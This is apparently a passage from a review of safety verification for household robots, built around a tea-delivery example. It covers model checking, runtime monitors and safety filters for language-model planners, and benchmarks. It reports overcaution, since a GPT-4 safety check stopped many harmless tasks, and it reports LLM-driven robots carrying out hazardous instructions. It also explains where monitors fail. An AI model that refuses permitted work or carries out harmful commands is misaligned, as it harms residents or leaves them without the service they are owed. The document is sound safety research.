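In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues modelled the Care-O-bot's default rules again, this time by hand for a different model checker, NuSMV. They let the sensor readings change at any moment, so the doorbell could ring while the fridge was open and the television was on. In the 2014 model, the doorbell never rang. They also included the robot's priorities, which the earlier model had left out. Answering the door has priority 70, warning about an open fridge 60 and going to the kitchen 40, and a more urgent behaviour can interrupt some of the others.

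They checked seven properties and found four to be false, as they had expected. For example, a robot told to go to the kitchen might never get there, because a more urgent behaviour could run first or interrupt it. They could no longer prove any of the properties from the 2014 study. Yet the new model had only 130,593 states, and each check took 6 to 12 seconds. The number of states searched is therefore a poor measure of how useful a proof is.

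Narrower statements could still be proved. For instance, once the fridge warning has started, the robot always finishes it, because nothing is allowed to interrupt it.

A property can be false even when the robot does what residents want, since most would want it to answer the door before it goes to the kitchen. But engineers can also use counterexamples to find rules that may need changing. The rule for the fridge warning, for example, also cancels any standing order to go to the sofa, so the resident might have to repeat the order. If a similar rule interrupted the tea delivery, the robot could be left holding a hot mug with no instruction on where to take it.

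### Combining proof, simulation and people

This work belonged to a British project, Trustworthy Robotic Assistants, which combined proofs, simulations and trials with people. *Can You Trust Your Robotic Assistant?*, by Amirabdollahian, Dautenhahn and colleagues, explains that each method has different limits. A proof covers every choice the robot can make, but only in a vastly simplified environment. A simulation can be more realistic, but it covers only selected cases and doesn't include a real person. A trial does involve real people, but researchers can run far fewer trials than simulations.

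*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) applies all three to a handover, which is closer to the tea delivery. BERT 2, a humanoid upper body, hands a person a part while the two assemble a table. It should let go only if its sensors show that the person is looking at the part, has a hand on it and is taking its weight.

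The team wrote each requirement as a formula for the model checker, an automatic check in a simulator that ran the robot's real code, and a plain description for the experiments. When the methods disagreed, the researchers looked for the error in the models, the requirements or the tools, corrected it and tried again until the results agreed. Comparing the methods can reveal errors in a model that a proof alone would not.

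Agreement between the proof, the simulation and the experiment is less reassuring if all three share an assumption. Webster and colleagues studied a typical user who knew the robot and intended to complete the handover. None of the three methods would cover a resident who is afraid of the robot or whose hand shakes.

### The chance of a violation

An ordinary model checker gives the same answer about the low table whether the toddler lives in the home or visits twice a year. In both homes she could come in, so the rule fails. *Probabilistic model checking* attaches a probability to each step and calculates the chance of a violation. Let q be the probability that the toddler comes in during any one minute. With the earlier figure of 31 minutes for the tea to cool to 50 °C,

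P(she comes in while the tea is hot) = 1 − (1 − q)³¹.

If q is 2%, the chance is about 47%. If q is 0.1%, it is about 3%. To keep the chance below 10%, q would have to be below about 0.34%. The calculation is easy, but it requires knowing how often the toddler comes in.

The BERT 2 model has the same difficulty. Webster and colleagues had no measurements, so they assumed that each sensor was right 95% of the time and that the person was completely reliable. Suppose a resident is looking at the mug and has her hand on it, but hasn't yet taken its weight. The robot lets go by mistake if the gaze and hand sensors are right and the pressure sensor is wrong, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.5%. If the robot takes ten readings with independent errors while she adjusts her grip, the chance of at least one wrong release is 37%. All three sensors must agree before the robot lets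 go, but the gaze and hand sensors give almost no protection when only the grip is missing.

Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, use this method for a robot that helps someone into a garment such as a jacket, which may snag. Their model has ten stages, including an undetected snag, a request for the person's help and an abandoned attempt. They require

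P(the robot eventually abandons the task) < 0.1

and a probability of more than 0.9 that the person is eventually dressed.

A model checker works out formulas for the main risks in advance, leaving the uncertain probabilities as unknowns. During dressing, the robot inserts its latest estimates into these formulas, which is much quicker than repeating the search. It updates each estimate p with

p = c/(c + k) × (starting estimate) + k/(c + k) × (observed rate),

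where k is the number of observations and c is the weight of the starting estimate. Recent observations count more towards the observed rate.

For the tea, the starting estimate might be a spill in 2% of handovers, with c = 50. If the resident then spills twice in ten handovers, and all ten count equally, the estimate rises to 5%. A robot with a limit of 3% would start using the table. It would have learned this from two spills, so it should practise with cold water.

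Rafiq and colleagues calculated their results for ranges of assumed probabilities. They found, for example, that reliable help from the person could make up for a robot that was bad at freeing snagged clothing by itself. They did not measure whether the robot dressed 90% of people successfully.

Two details also need correcting before anyone relies on the figures. In the published code, the robot can start again after it abandons an attempt, so "eventually dressed" includes a success on the fifth try. An engineer who wants 90% success per attempt has to end the model at the first failure. The simplified formula printed for undetected snags gives an impossible probability of about −1.6 when the detection probability is 0.9 and the probability of continuing to monitor without acting is 0.5. Rafiq and colleagues say they plotted a normalised version, but a robot would need the correct formula.

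Some inputs can come from smaller models. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025), which also deals with a dressing robot, uses one model for the probability that the robot picks the garment off a peg within 90 seconds and another for the accuracy of the software that judges the user's state. For the tea, separate models could cover the gripper and the child detector, so a new camera would require changing only one of them.

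### When the owner adds a rule

A manufacturer's proof covers the rules the robot had when it left the factory. *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference* (Koay, Webster and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when users add their own rules. Users choose on a screen what the Care-O-bot should do and when, and the software then compares the new behaviour with the existing ones.

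Let P(b) be the set of conditions that must all be true before the robot can start behaviour b. Behaviour b₁ *overrides* b₂ if

P(b₁) ⊆ P(b₂) and b₁ has the higher priority.

Suppose the robot can start behaviour b₁ whenever it can start behaviour b₂. If b₁ has the higher priority, b₂ never runs. If the priorities are equal, b₁ *interferes* with b₂, and the robot may choose either. For example, an existing rule might send the robot to the kitchen when the fridge is open. A user then adds a rule that sends it to the sofa to report the open fridge if somebody is sitting there. If the new rule has a lower priority, the robot will never follow it. The software can find such problems in less than a second. It also warns about milder cases, in which one behaviour only sometimes displaces another.

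Twenty people aged 26 to 69 tried the system in the Robot House. They played technicians who were setting up the robot for Ethel, a fictional older woman. When the kettle was on, the robot was instructed both to go to the kitchen and raise its tray, and to ask "Are you making tea?" and go to the sofa. Both behaviours had the same priority. Each participant worked on one set of conflicting instructions with warnings and another without, and half had the warnings first. A warning showed the two behaviours and the condition they shared, and let the participant change something or ignore the problem.

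| Rating | With warnings | Without warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Helped me resolve inconsistencies (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Helped me understand interference (1 to 5) | 4.45 | 3.8 |
| General usability (0 to 100) | 80 | 78 |

The first two differences were statistically significant, and usability hardly changed. People who had programmed robots before did not differ significantly from those who hadn't, but with groups of eight and twelve, the study could easily have missed a difference. The ratings also measure participants' opinions of the warnings, not how many conflicts they resolved correctly. Seventeen of the 20 participants had interacted with robots before. Koay and colleagues want larger studies with older adults and people with dementia, ideally in their own homes.

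This is close to what an owner who personalises a robot would need, but the check would miss an important conflict in the tea delivery. Suppose the resident teaches the robot two rules: "when the kettle has boiled, bring tea to the low table" and "when a child is in the room, keep hot drinks in the kitchen". Both conditions can be true at once, but the software gives no warning because neither set of conditions contains the other. The first rule alone would also produce no warning, because the software checks whether behaviours displace each other, not whether they are dangerous.

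A full model check could find both problems. Koay and colleagues chose the simpler comparison because they thought a model checker's output would be hard to explain to users. *Verification for a Robotic Assistant* describes Gainer's program, which converts the Care-O-bot's rules into input for the model checker NuSMV and needs human help only when a rule is ambiguous. A robot could therefore repeat the check whenever its owner taught it something, and present any counterexample as a short story, as suggested earlier for checking formulas: "The kettle boiled, your grandchild came in, and I put the tea next to her."

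### Plans written by a language model

Engineers could translate the Care-O-bot's decisions because they were already written as rules. A newer robot may use a vision-language model to generate a plan when it needs one. Nobody can prove anything about that plan before it is generated, but software can check it before the robot moves.

Checking one plan is much easier than checking everything the robot might do. Suppose a language model proposes four steps: pour the tea, carry it to the living room, fit the lid, and put the mug on the high counter. The checker computes which facts are true after each step. It has no information about whether a child is in the living room, so it must allow for one. The second step could therefore break the lid rule. The checker returns that step to the language model, which can move "fit the lid" before it.

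*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* gives an example of a plan's formal specification. The robot has to pick up a blue ball from under a table and release it at a potted conifer:

F(A ∧ F(B ∧ F(C ∧ F D))).

A means that the robot is near the ball, B that it picks the ball up, C that it is near the conifer, and D that it releases the ball there. The formula requires these events in order but doesn't forbid any actions, so a robot that knocked over a vase on the way would still satisfy it. The researchers therefore ran a separate collision check, which covered 184 frames of the picking movement and all 249 frames of the release.

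The software also keeps a file for each step of the final plan and verifies digital fingerprints of the plan and the files. This guards against executing a different plan from the one that was approved.

*VerifyLLM* (2025) uses a language model to verify the robot's plan before execution. A language model might detect a missing step that no written rule covers, such as finding out whether the resident can drink milk. But its approval is only a judgement and may repeat the plan's mistakes. One sensible design would use the model to flag problems but never to override a formal checker that had found a breach.

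A formal checker can also approve a bad plan. If nothing in the plan marks the drink as hot, the lid rule never applies, so the checker should determine whether the drink is hot from the robot's own records and not from the language model's wording. A vision-language-action model may produce no readable plan, in which case the checks have to take place while the robot moves.

### From the model to the living room

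Whether a proof carries over to a real home depends on which events the model allows. Let T_model be the set of all event sequences in the model and T_home the set of those that can happen in the home. If the model describes the relevant facts correctly, an "always" rule proved for the model also holds in the home when

T_home ⊆ T_model.

A single real sequence outside the model breaks this condition. A model in which the doorbell can ring at any time therefore gives a stronger proof than one in which it never rings. However, the freer model also includes absurd events, such as a doorbell that never stops ringing, which may make a reasonable robot fail verification. Engineers can exclude these events, but each exclusion is another assumption about the home.

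A freer model is also larger. The number of states can double with each added yes-or-no fact, a problem known as *state explosion*. Adding the lid, the dog, the wet floor, the tremor and whether the tea is hot could take the six-state model to 192 states. Twenty more facts could bring it to about 200 million.

Engineers respond by leaving detail out of their models. Dixon and colleagues omitted delays of a minute or less and represented a one-hour wait in 15-minute steps. This is accurate enough for deciding when to ask about television, but a model of the tea delivery with the same simplifications would leave out the few seconds in which a toddler can run to the table.

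The people in a model are harder to get right than the timing. Engineers can use four and a half days of one person's recorded activities to correct a model of that person, but the recording includes no visits from a grandchild. Letting the modelled resident combine her recorded activities freely produces new sequences of those activities, but no new people. A model can also leave out objects and pets. If it has no dog, a search can't find the sequence in which the dog knocks the mug off the table. Once someone thinks of the dog, an engineer can add it and repeat the proof.

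Rafiq and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully capture the robot's continuous movement. In the six-state model, "carrying the tea" always ends with the mug upright on the table, so the proof does not cover what happens if a wheel slips on a puddle.

The robot can check some assumptions while it works. If the proof assumes that the living-room door is shut, a sensor can alert the robot when somebody opens it. This helps only with assumptions that someone has written down, and the warning may come too late. The engineer should add the door sensor, its delay and the time the robot needs to lift the mug to the model, then run the search again. If the toddler can still reach the mug before the robot lifts it, the sensor is not enough and the delivery has to change.

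## What can keep the robot within its constraints while it moves?

A toddler can run in or a wheel can slip after a plan has passed its checks, so the robot also needs checks while it works. A *monitor* examines each planned step, such as "carry the tea across the hall", and rejects it if it would break a rule. If the hall floor is wet, the monitor can make the planner choose another route. A *safety filter* checks the motion commands many times a second and changes them when necessary. If the robot is approaching the resident too fast, the filter can cut its speed from 0.3 to 0.1 metres per second without changing the plan.

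### Rejecting a planned step

Woodman, Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory described a precursor in 2012. Their safety-driven controller had a separate layer, built from the results of a hazard analysis, that could stop the robot's ordinary software from doing something unsafe.

Yang, Raman and colleagues built a monitor for robots whose plans come from a language model (*Plug in the Safety Chip*, 2023). A person states a rule in English, a language model translates it into temporal logic, and someone who can read the notation checks the formula. Software turns the formula into an *automaton*, a diagram of states that records what has happened so far. For the spill rule, the automaton needs the states "no wet patch" and "wet patch". A spill moves it into "wet patch", and a successful check of the floor moves it back. While it is in "wet patch", the monitor rejects any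 step that crosses the patch.

The human check is necessary even for simple sentences. In one of the paper's examples, "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" becomes

¬grabbed(pie) U in(salmon, freezer).

The formula obliges the robot to put the fish away eventually, which the sentence doesn't, and the fridge has become a freezer.

When the Safety Chip rejects a step, it gives the language model planner an explanation. In an example from the paper, a robot plans to walk straight to the bathroom although it has to enter the living room first. The monitor detects the violation, a language model explains it, and the planner tries again. Without the explanation, the planner would probably propose a similar step, because its prompt would not have changed.

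Yang and colleagues tested the Safety Chip on a real robot and in VirtualHome, a household simulator. The simulated tests had 20 tasks with five rules each, such as closing the fridge after opening it. They compared a GPT-4 planner that didn't know the rules, the same planner with the rules in its prompt, and the planner with the Safety Chip. They report that the Safety Chip version kept strictly to its constraints, even complex ones.

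The Safety Chip relies on its monitor always having the correct facts. In VirtualHome, the monitor read the positions and states of objects directly from the simulator. A home robot has to work these out from its sensors and records, which may wrongly list a floor as dry when it is still wet from wiping. The Safety Chip approves or rejects whole actions, so it can't choose a safe speed for carrying a mug past somebody.

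### Slowing down before the limit

A filter needs a measure of how far the robot is from danger. Let x be the state of the robot and its surroundings, and let h(x) be a number that is zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. If the filter acted only when h reached zero, the robot might be moving too fast to stop. Engineers therefore limit how quickly h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h,

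where α is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. When h is zero, it may not fall at all. If h falls as fast as the rule allows, then

h(t) = h(0) × e^(−αt),

which approaches zero but never reaches it. A robot that starts in a safe state and always obeys the inequality therefore stays safe. If the robot always has a command that satisfies the inequality, h is a *control barrier function*.

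Suppose the robot may come no nearer than 0.7 metres to the seated resident, which is the reach assumed for her earlier. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.7. If the robot drives towards her at speed u and she moves towards it at speed v_p, h changes at the rate −u − v_p. Putting this into the inequality gives

u ≤ α × (d − 0.7) − v_p.

The smallest change that satisfies the inequality is to leave the planner's command alone if it is below this limit and otherwise reduce it to the limit:

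u_safe = min(u_planned, α × (d − 0.7) − v_p).

The table uses an invented α of 0.5 per second, a resident who stays seated (v_p = 0) and a planner that always requests 0.3 metres per second.

| Distance to the resident | Highest speed allowed | Robot's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 0.65 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| 1.3 m | 0.30 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.9 m | 0.10 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
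| 0.7 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The choice of α also affects how hard the robot brakes while carrying the tea. When the filter slows the robot for a stationary person, the deceleration is α × u. With α at 0.5, it never exceeds 0.15 m/s². With α at 2, the robot keeps its full speed until it is 0.85 metres from the person and then has to brake at 0.6 m/s², nearly twice the gentle braking assumed earlier for an open mug.

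The toddler is assumed to reach 0.5 metres and run at 1.5 metres per second, so the limit becomes 0.5 × (d − 0.5) − 1.5. The robot has to stand still when she is 3.5 metres away and back away at 0.3 metres per second when she is 2.9 metres away. If it can't reverse any faster, no command satisfies the inequality once she comes closer. She then gains on the robot at 1.2 metres per second and can reach the mug two seconds later. Changing α doesn't help, because she is faster than the robot. If the maker relies on lifting the mug, as suggested earlier, the arm has to finish the lift within those two seconds without spilling.

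### A sponge and a cup of water

In a room full of objects, a filter has to satisfy many such inequalities at once. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter for a robot arm, some of whose inequalities depend on what the arm is holding. The software first combines 50 to 200 colour and depth images into a labelled 3D map, then asks GPT-4o about each object in the scene. For a cup of water and a laptop, GPT-4o answers that the cup should not go above the laptop, the arm should approach the laptop cautiously, and the cup should stay upright. A dry sponge needs none of these restrictions.

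To represent "above the laptop", the software extends the laptop's shape upwards beyond the arm's workspace and fits a smooth surface around the result. The function h is positive outside this surface. "Cautiously" lowers the limit on how fast h can fall, in one demonstration from h² to ¼h². The filter then searches the joint speeds that satisfy all the inequalities, including those for avoiding collisions, and chooses the closest to the commanded speeds, 45 times a second.

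Brunke and colleagues compared no filter, a filter against collisions and other physical limits, and the semantic filter. People steered the arm remotely along five paths for each of eight combinations of scene and load, making 40 paths per method. For five of the combinations, the table shows the average share of time the robot broke at least one constraint.

| Load and nearby objects | No filter | Physical filter | Semantic filter |
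|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge, books | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water, books | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Cup of water, laptop and books | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Lit candle, balloons and paper towel | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Knife, balloons and paper towel | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column show only that the filter enforced the constraints it was given. Brunke and colleagues separately tested how well the language model writes the semantic constraints, using a set of more than 50. With one question per object and relationship, GPT-4o found 99% of the correct constraints, but only 60% of those it produced were correct. When they asked for everything at once, the figures were 78% and 29%. They also adjusted the final prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data, so the prompt may do worse in a new home.

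The unnecessary constraints may make the robot take longer routes, but filtering doesn't have to slow people down. In a small comparison, people steering the arm to move bottles completed 132 tasks an hour with the filter and 120 without it. The share of time spent breaching a constraint fell from 5% to zero with the filter.

These results apply to the tea with two limitations. The scenes were static, so the tests didn't include a toddler walking up to the arm. The filter also penalizes tilting the cup rather than enforcing a limit on the tilt. It reduced the arm's median turning speed by 75% when the arm held water instead of a sponge, but it can still tilt the cup if that is the only way to satisfy the other constraints.

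### When it is already too late

In the toddler example, the robot could be 2.5 metres from the child, with the tea still out of her reach, but be unable to keep it out of reach by driving. *Reachability analysis* finds such states in advance. An engineer specifies the states to avoid, how the robot can move and how strongly disturbances such as wheel slip may affect it. The computer works backwards from the unsafe states to find every state from which the robot could still end up in one, even with its best possible response. A filter can let the planner control the robot outside this larger set and take over at its edge.

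Suppose the robot is driving straight towards a puddle at 0.3 metres per second. With the reaction and braking times assumed earlier, it needs about 0.2 metres to stop. If the puddle is 0.1 metres ahead and the robot can't steer round it, it is still on dry floor but will get wet. The analysis includes that position in the set to avoid.

These calculations can be slow, which is a problem if the unsafe area changes during the task. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, let a person add unsafe areas with commands such as "Don't drive over the rug". Much as in Feng and colleagues' system, a vision model finds the rug and the software marks it on the floor map. The software then updates the reachability calculation, starting from the previous answer because most of the map hasn't changed.

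Of four versions tested in two simulated homes, one with an exercise area and the other with an expensive rug, only the version with both the language command and the reachability filter avoided the forbidden area and all the obstacles. The filter was in control for 24% of the journey in one home and 62% in the other. On LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, the same version went round an area marked with caution tape and reached its destination in 26 seconds. A planner that didn't know about the tape drove through the area and arrived in 18 seconds.

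The wording of the command greatly affected the size of the area the software marked. The area was 0.83 times the correct size when the person mentioned the "floormat and weights", and four times too large when the person said "exercise station".

Santos and colleagues also varied when they gave the command, at 6, 9 or 12 seconds into a simulated journey. Updating the filter took 3 seconds, and the robot couldn't completely avoid the area when the command came at 12 seconds. With the same delay, the tea robot would travel 0.9 metres before the update finished and another 0.2 metres while stopping, so the resident would have to warn it about a puddle while it was at least 1.1 metres away. A toddler can run 4.5 metres in 3 seconds, so a spoken warning about her would probably come too late.

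Reachability and barrier functions are harder to use when the danger is difficult to express as a position or speed. For example, whether a tray of cups will topple depends on weight, friction and how the cups lean on one another. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy's Latent Safety Filters (2025) apply reachability to the internal state of a learned model instead of to measured positions. According to Tsai and colleagues, these filters learn to predict outcomes such as toppling. A filter's warnings can be only as good as its predictions, so a model trained without examples of top-heavy mugs may not predict that one will fall.

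Tsai and colleagues also describe several designs from 2026. One uses a vision-language model to predict physical events and checks whether the robot still has time for a backup manoeuvre. Another gives a small safety module its own sensors, so it can react without waiting for the large model that controls the robot. A third learns to recognise when a humanoid can no longer bring its whole body to a safe stop.

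### When stopping spills the tea

Many filters fall back on stopping, but braking hard can throw hot tea out of an open mug. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, measured this with a Franka arm carrying water in a cylinder 80 millimetres wide. Their controller treats the water as a pendulum that swings when the container speeds up or slows down. It repeatedly plans the quickest stop that should keep the water surface tilted less than 5 degrees relative to the container. The arm was moving at about half a metre per second when it began to stop. The table gives the measurements from the study's April 2026 version.

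| Method of stopping | Stopping time | Largest tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the liquid | 0.73 s | 22.3° |
| Modelling the liquid | 0.87 s | 5.3° |
| Modelling it with a pendulum 50% too short | 0.99 s | 1.8° |
| Modelling it with a pendulum 50% too long | 0.86 s | 8.1° |

Water spilled when the robot stopped without accounting for the liquid. Modelling the liquid largely prevented this but made the stop 0.14 seconds longer. If the arm had braked evenly, the extra time would have added about 3 centimetres of travel. The last two rows show why the robot has to know its load, since the length of the pendulum depends on the shape of the container and the depth of the liquid.

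The study also suggests a simpler remedy. In a cylinder of radius R, a tilt of β raises the liquid at the wall by

R × tan β.

For 22.3 degrees, this is 16.4 millimetres. By this formula, a container with 2 centimetres of free space above the liquid would have held the water even during the hard stop. Serving the resident less tea would let the robot brake harder for the toddler. Real mugs need their own tests because, as Hynninen and Kyrki point out, their shapes make the liquid harder to model.

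The controller may also move the container in any direction while stopping, because it treats all directions as equally dangerous. A smooth stop that swings the mug towards the toddler could be worse than a small spill on the floor. Hynninen and Kyrki leave directional hazards to future work. They also assume the liquid is calm when the stop begins, so the robot needs a planner that avoids sloshing throughout the journey.

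Like the upright rule in the semantic filter, the 5-degree limit is a penalty, so the software can exceed it if necessary. This is useful when the robot can't satisfy every rule, but the designer has to decide how heavily to penalize each breach. Avoiding the toddler should usually come before keeping the floor dry. If stopping in time would throw hot tea over her, both stopping and continuing could hurt her, and the robot should have slowed down earlier.

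Stopping can also make a two-legged robot fall, and a robot that drops its load in an emergency may hit someone's foot. Tsai and colleagues suggest comparing the same delivery with an empty container and a full one when a person steps into the robot's path. The usual stop works when the container is empty. When it is full, a gentler stop could avoid both hitting the person and spilling the contents, but only if the robot starts slowing down sooner. So before anyone gets in the way, the robot has to recognize that its load limits how it can stop.

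### Hazards out of view

A robot may also approve a dangerous step because the hazard has left its camera's view. Suppose it passes a toddler sitting behind an armchair and then turns towards the low table. The table will seem safe if the robot judges its next step from the current image alone.

*Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeMem, a monitor that keeps track of objects after they leave the camera's view. It stores them in a graph with relationships such as "on", "in" and "near". Before each action, a language model checks the graph for risks and has the planner choose another action if it finds one. In one test, the robot had to water a plant. It had earlier seen a power strip beside the plant, so it moved the plant away before watering it, even though the strip was no longer in view.

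The SafeMem tests took household tasks from IS-Bench, the simulator used for HomeGuard, but gave the robot only one forward-facing camera. SafeMem completed 59% of the tasks safely. Three other planners completed 0% to 17% safely, although they completed 59% to 83% if safety is ignored. On a real arm, SafeMem completed all ten runs of each of four tasks safely, while those planners never completed more than one run in ten safely.

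The form of the memory mattered. The safe success rate was 21% with no memory, 17% when the risk checker received a list of objects without their relationships, and 13% when it received all the past images instead of the graph. In the tea example, knowing that the toddler is near the table is more useful than knowing only that she is in the home.

In these tests, SafeMem ignored one warning in five at random so that the planner and risk checker couldn't block each other forever. When it acted on every warning, violations fell from 6 in 17 to 3 in 17 and safe success rose to 67%. Li and colleagues accept that more dangerous settings need a fallback that halts the robot instead of ignoring warnings. If the robot is carrying hot tea, the fallback should put the mug somewhere safe before halting.

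SafeMem can warn only about hazards that the robot has seen, so it would miss a toddler who had always been behind the armchair. A child's remembered position can also go out of date much faster than a power strip's. Ten seconds after seeing a child, the robot should either look again or assume she could be anywhere she could have reached in that time.

### The right rule and a way to obey it

Memory can help the robot apply the right rule, but the robot must also be able to obey it. Tsai and colleagues call these properties *protection validity* and *protection viability*. Protection is valid if the active constraints express what safety requires, given the present situation and earlier events. It is viable if the robot still has a justified way to satisfy those constraints.

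A loose lid can affect both. Suppose the robot is carrying a lidded mug and the toddler is 1.8 metres away. With the lid on, the robot can brake hard and needs only the 1.4 metres or so calculated earlier, so she is far enough away. Then the lid slips off. If the robot doesn't notice, it keeps applying the 1.4-metre rule, which is no longer valid. If it does notice, it switches to the valid rule, which requires 2.3 metres for gentle braking, but she is already too close for the robot to satisfy that rule by stopping gently.

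A maker could prevent this by requiring a distance of 2.3 metres even when the lid is on, unless the lid locks and a sensor confirms that it is locked. The robot would stay that far away more often than necessary, but it would have room to stop if the lid came loose.

The robot also has to react quickly to keep a safe response available. Tsai and colleagues point out that the delay that matters is the time from a change in the room to a change in the robot's motion, so sending commands often is not enough. This delay includes the time taken by the camera, the model and the controller, as well as by any movements the robot has already committed to. A filter that runs 45 times a second can still be using a map that is three seconds old.

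A delivery counts as *safe non-completion* if it ends without harm but the resident gets no tea. For example, a robot that puts the mug on a high counter and asks for help has failed the task but met its safety constraint.

### What a filter guarantees

The guarantee of a barrier or reachability filter has the form

if x(0) ∈ S and the assumptions hold, then x(t) ∉ F for every later t,

where F is the set of unsafe states, as before, and S is the set of states from which the filter can keep the robot out of F. Sinha and colleagues report that engineers have used such methods successfully on self-driving vehicles, drones and four-legged robots, for which they can describe F in physical terms. The guarantee is mathematical, but each assumption is a claim about the robot or the home.

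| Assumption | How the tea delivery could break it |
|---|---|
| The robot starts in S | The toddler is already holding the mug when the filter starts |
| F includes the harmful states | F includes collisions but not spills |
| The software knows the state within a stated error | The camera places the toddler half a metre too far away |
| The model allows for the robot's real motion | A wheel slides further on the puddle than the model allows |
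| Every state in S has a permitted command that keeps the robot in S | The toddler runs faster than the robot can reverse |
| The motors carry out the filtered commands in time | A busy processor sends the command to stop half a second late |

Engineers can allow for some of these problems with a margin. If the measured distance d may be wrong by up to e, they can use h = d − d_min − e, where d_min is the smallest distance they want to permit. With an error of 0.15 metres, the robot would stop 0.85 metres from the seated resident instead of 0.7. Santos and colleagues make their filter act slightly early to allow for delays. A margin doesn't help if the camera fails to detect the toddler.

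The row about permitted commands also explains why a motion filter can't protect a mug that the robot has left on the low table. While the robot holds the mug, its speed affects how quickly the distance between mug and child shrinks. After it lets go, only the toddler's movement does:

dh/dt = −v_p.

The robot's command no longer appears in the equation, so the filter has nothing to adjust. The robot would have to return and pick up the mug before she got there, so before it opens the gripper, it must decide whether to use the table.

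## What do tests show about safety in ordinary homes?

A filter can keep the mug away from the toddler only if its assumptions are true. No proof can establish that a camera will recognise a child in a dim hall, so makers have to test that. Tests range from written questions to years of use in people's homes, and those least like a home leave out the most.

| Evidence | In the tea delivery | What it can miss |
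|---|---|---|
| Judging text or images | A model looks at a photo and answers whether the low table is safe | Whether the robot would act on the answer |
| Planning in a simulator | A model chooses steps such as "pour", "carry" and "place" | Slips and spills within a step |
| Simulated manipulation | A model moves a simulated arm | Real sensors, real liquids and real people |
| Laboratory trials | A real robot carries water past a padded dummy | Hazards that nobody thought to stage |
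| Trials with residents | The robot serves tea in somebody's home for weeks | Rare accidents, and what happens when no engineer is watching |
| Records of deployed robots | Owners report scalds and breakages | Near misses, unreported injuries and the number of deliveries |

ASIMOV, HomeGuard's image tests and the user-profile benchmarks belong in the first row. Tests in the next two rows have grown quickly in number because researchers can repeat dangerous failures, such as a robot starting a kitchen fire, as often as they like in simulation.

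### Dangerous requests

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether robots controlled by language models would carry out dangerous requests in a simulated home. The benchmark has 750 tasks. Three hundred are specific hazardous instructions, such as breaking a vase, and another 100 describe a hazard in four wordings, from concrete to abstract. In both groups, a robot is unsafe if it does what it was told. Another 50 are longer jobs with a risky step, such as cooking a potato on a burner that the robot must turn off within two steps. In these, a robot is unsafe if it finishes the job without taking the precaution. The remaining 300 are harmless instructions, similar in length to the specific hazardous ones.

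Yin and colleagues combined nine published planner designs with GPT-4. The most cautious design, ReAct, refused 10% of the specific hazardous instructions, and six designs refused almost none. Changing the language model made little difference. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest model in the benchmark's current version, was only slightly better at avoiding these hazards.

ReAct refused 19% of hazardous requests when they were worded most concretely and 48% when they were worded most abstractly. Abstract wording mentions the harm, as in "causing harm to property", but to recognize the danger in a concrete request, such as putting eggs in the microwave and turning it on, the robot has to know that eggs burst. A resident who asks for tea on the low table is also making a concrete request.

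A robot can also avoid harm through incompetence. One design, CoELA, completed only 16% of the specific hazardous tasks although it refused practically none, mainly because its plans seldom worked. Yin and colleagues separate caution from bad planning with a simple model. If θ is the share of safe tasks that a robot completes when it doesn't refuse, and α is the probability that it recognises a danger and avoids it, then

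share of unrefused hazardous tasks completed = θ × (1 − α).

Suppose a robot completes 60% of the safe tasks and 45% of the hazardous ones. It deliberately avoids 15% of the hazardous tasks and would fail another 40% anyway, so α is 15/60, or 25%. This calculation assumes that both sets are equally difficult, which Yin and colleagues tried to ensure by matching the number of steps. For all nine designs, bad planning prevented more harm than refusals and deliberate avoidance together.

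A low accident count can be misleading, as the results for long jobs show. A design called KARMA finished 70% of these jobs safely and 11% unsafely. ReAct finished 4% safely and 8% unsafely, and did not complete the rest. ReAct finished a smaller share of all the jobs unsafely, but two-thirds of the jobs it did finish were unsafe, compared with about one in seven for KARMA.

A robot that refuses every task gets a perfect score on the hazardous ones, so tests also need harmless tasks. When Yin and colleagues added a GPT-4 check that could stop any dangerous step, it blocked some hazards but also stopped many harmless tasks, and it barely helped with long tasks.

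Newer models are better at recognising these dangers in pictures. In Lu and colleagues' HomeGuard paper, Gemini 3 Pro judged SafeAgentBench cases from an image and an instruction, without having to plan or carry out the task. It flagged 72% of the hazardous cases, but also 32% of the safe ones.

### Hazards that appear along the way

Many household hazards come from the robot's own actions. A robot may open a cupboard to fetch a plate and find that the plate is dirty, or turn on a stove that it must later turn off. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 such risks. For each risk, the software checks a safety condition at a specified moment. About a quarter of the conditions apply before a risky step, such as "the plate is clean" before food goes on it. The rest apply afterwards, such as "the stove is off" after cooking.

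The timing matters because a later action can hide a mistake. If the robot puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate, the kitchen looks fine at the end, so a test that examines only the final scene would pass the robot.

The researchers gave each model one of three safety prompts: a general reminder, an instruction to list the risks before planning, or the exact conditions it had to meet.

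| Model | Prompt | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General reminder | 81% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | List the risks first | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | Exact conditions | 76% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General reminder | 79% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | List the risks first | 75% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Exact conditions | 66% | 59% |

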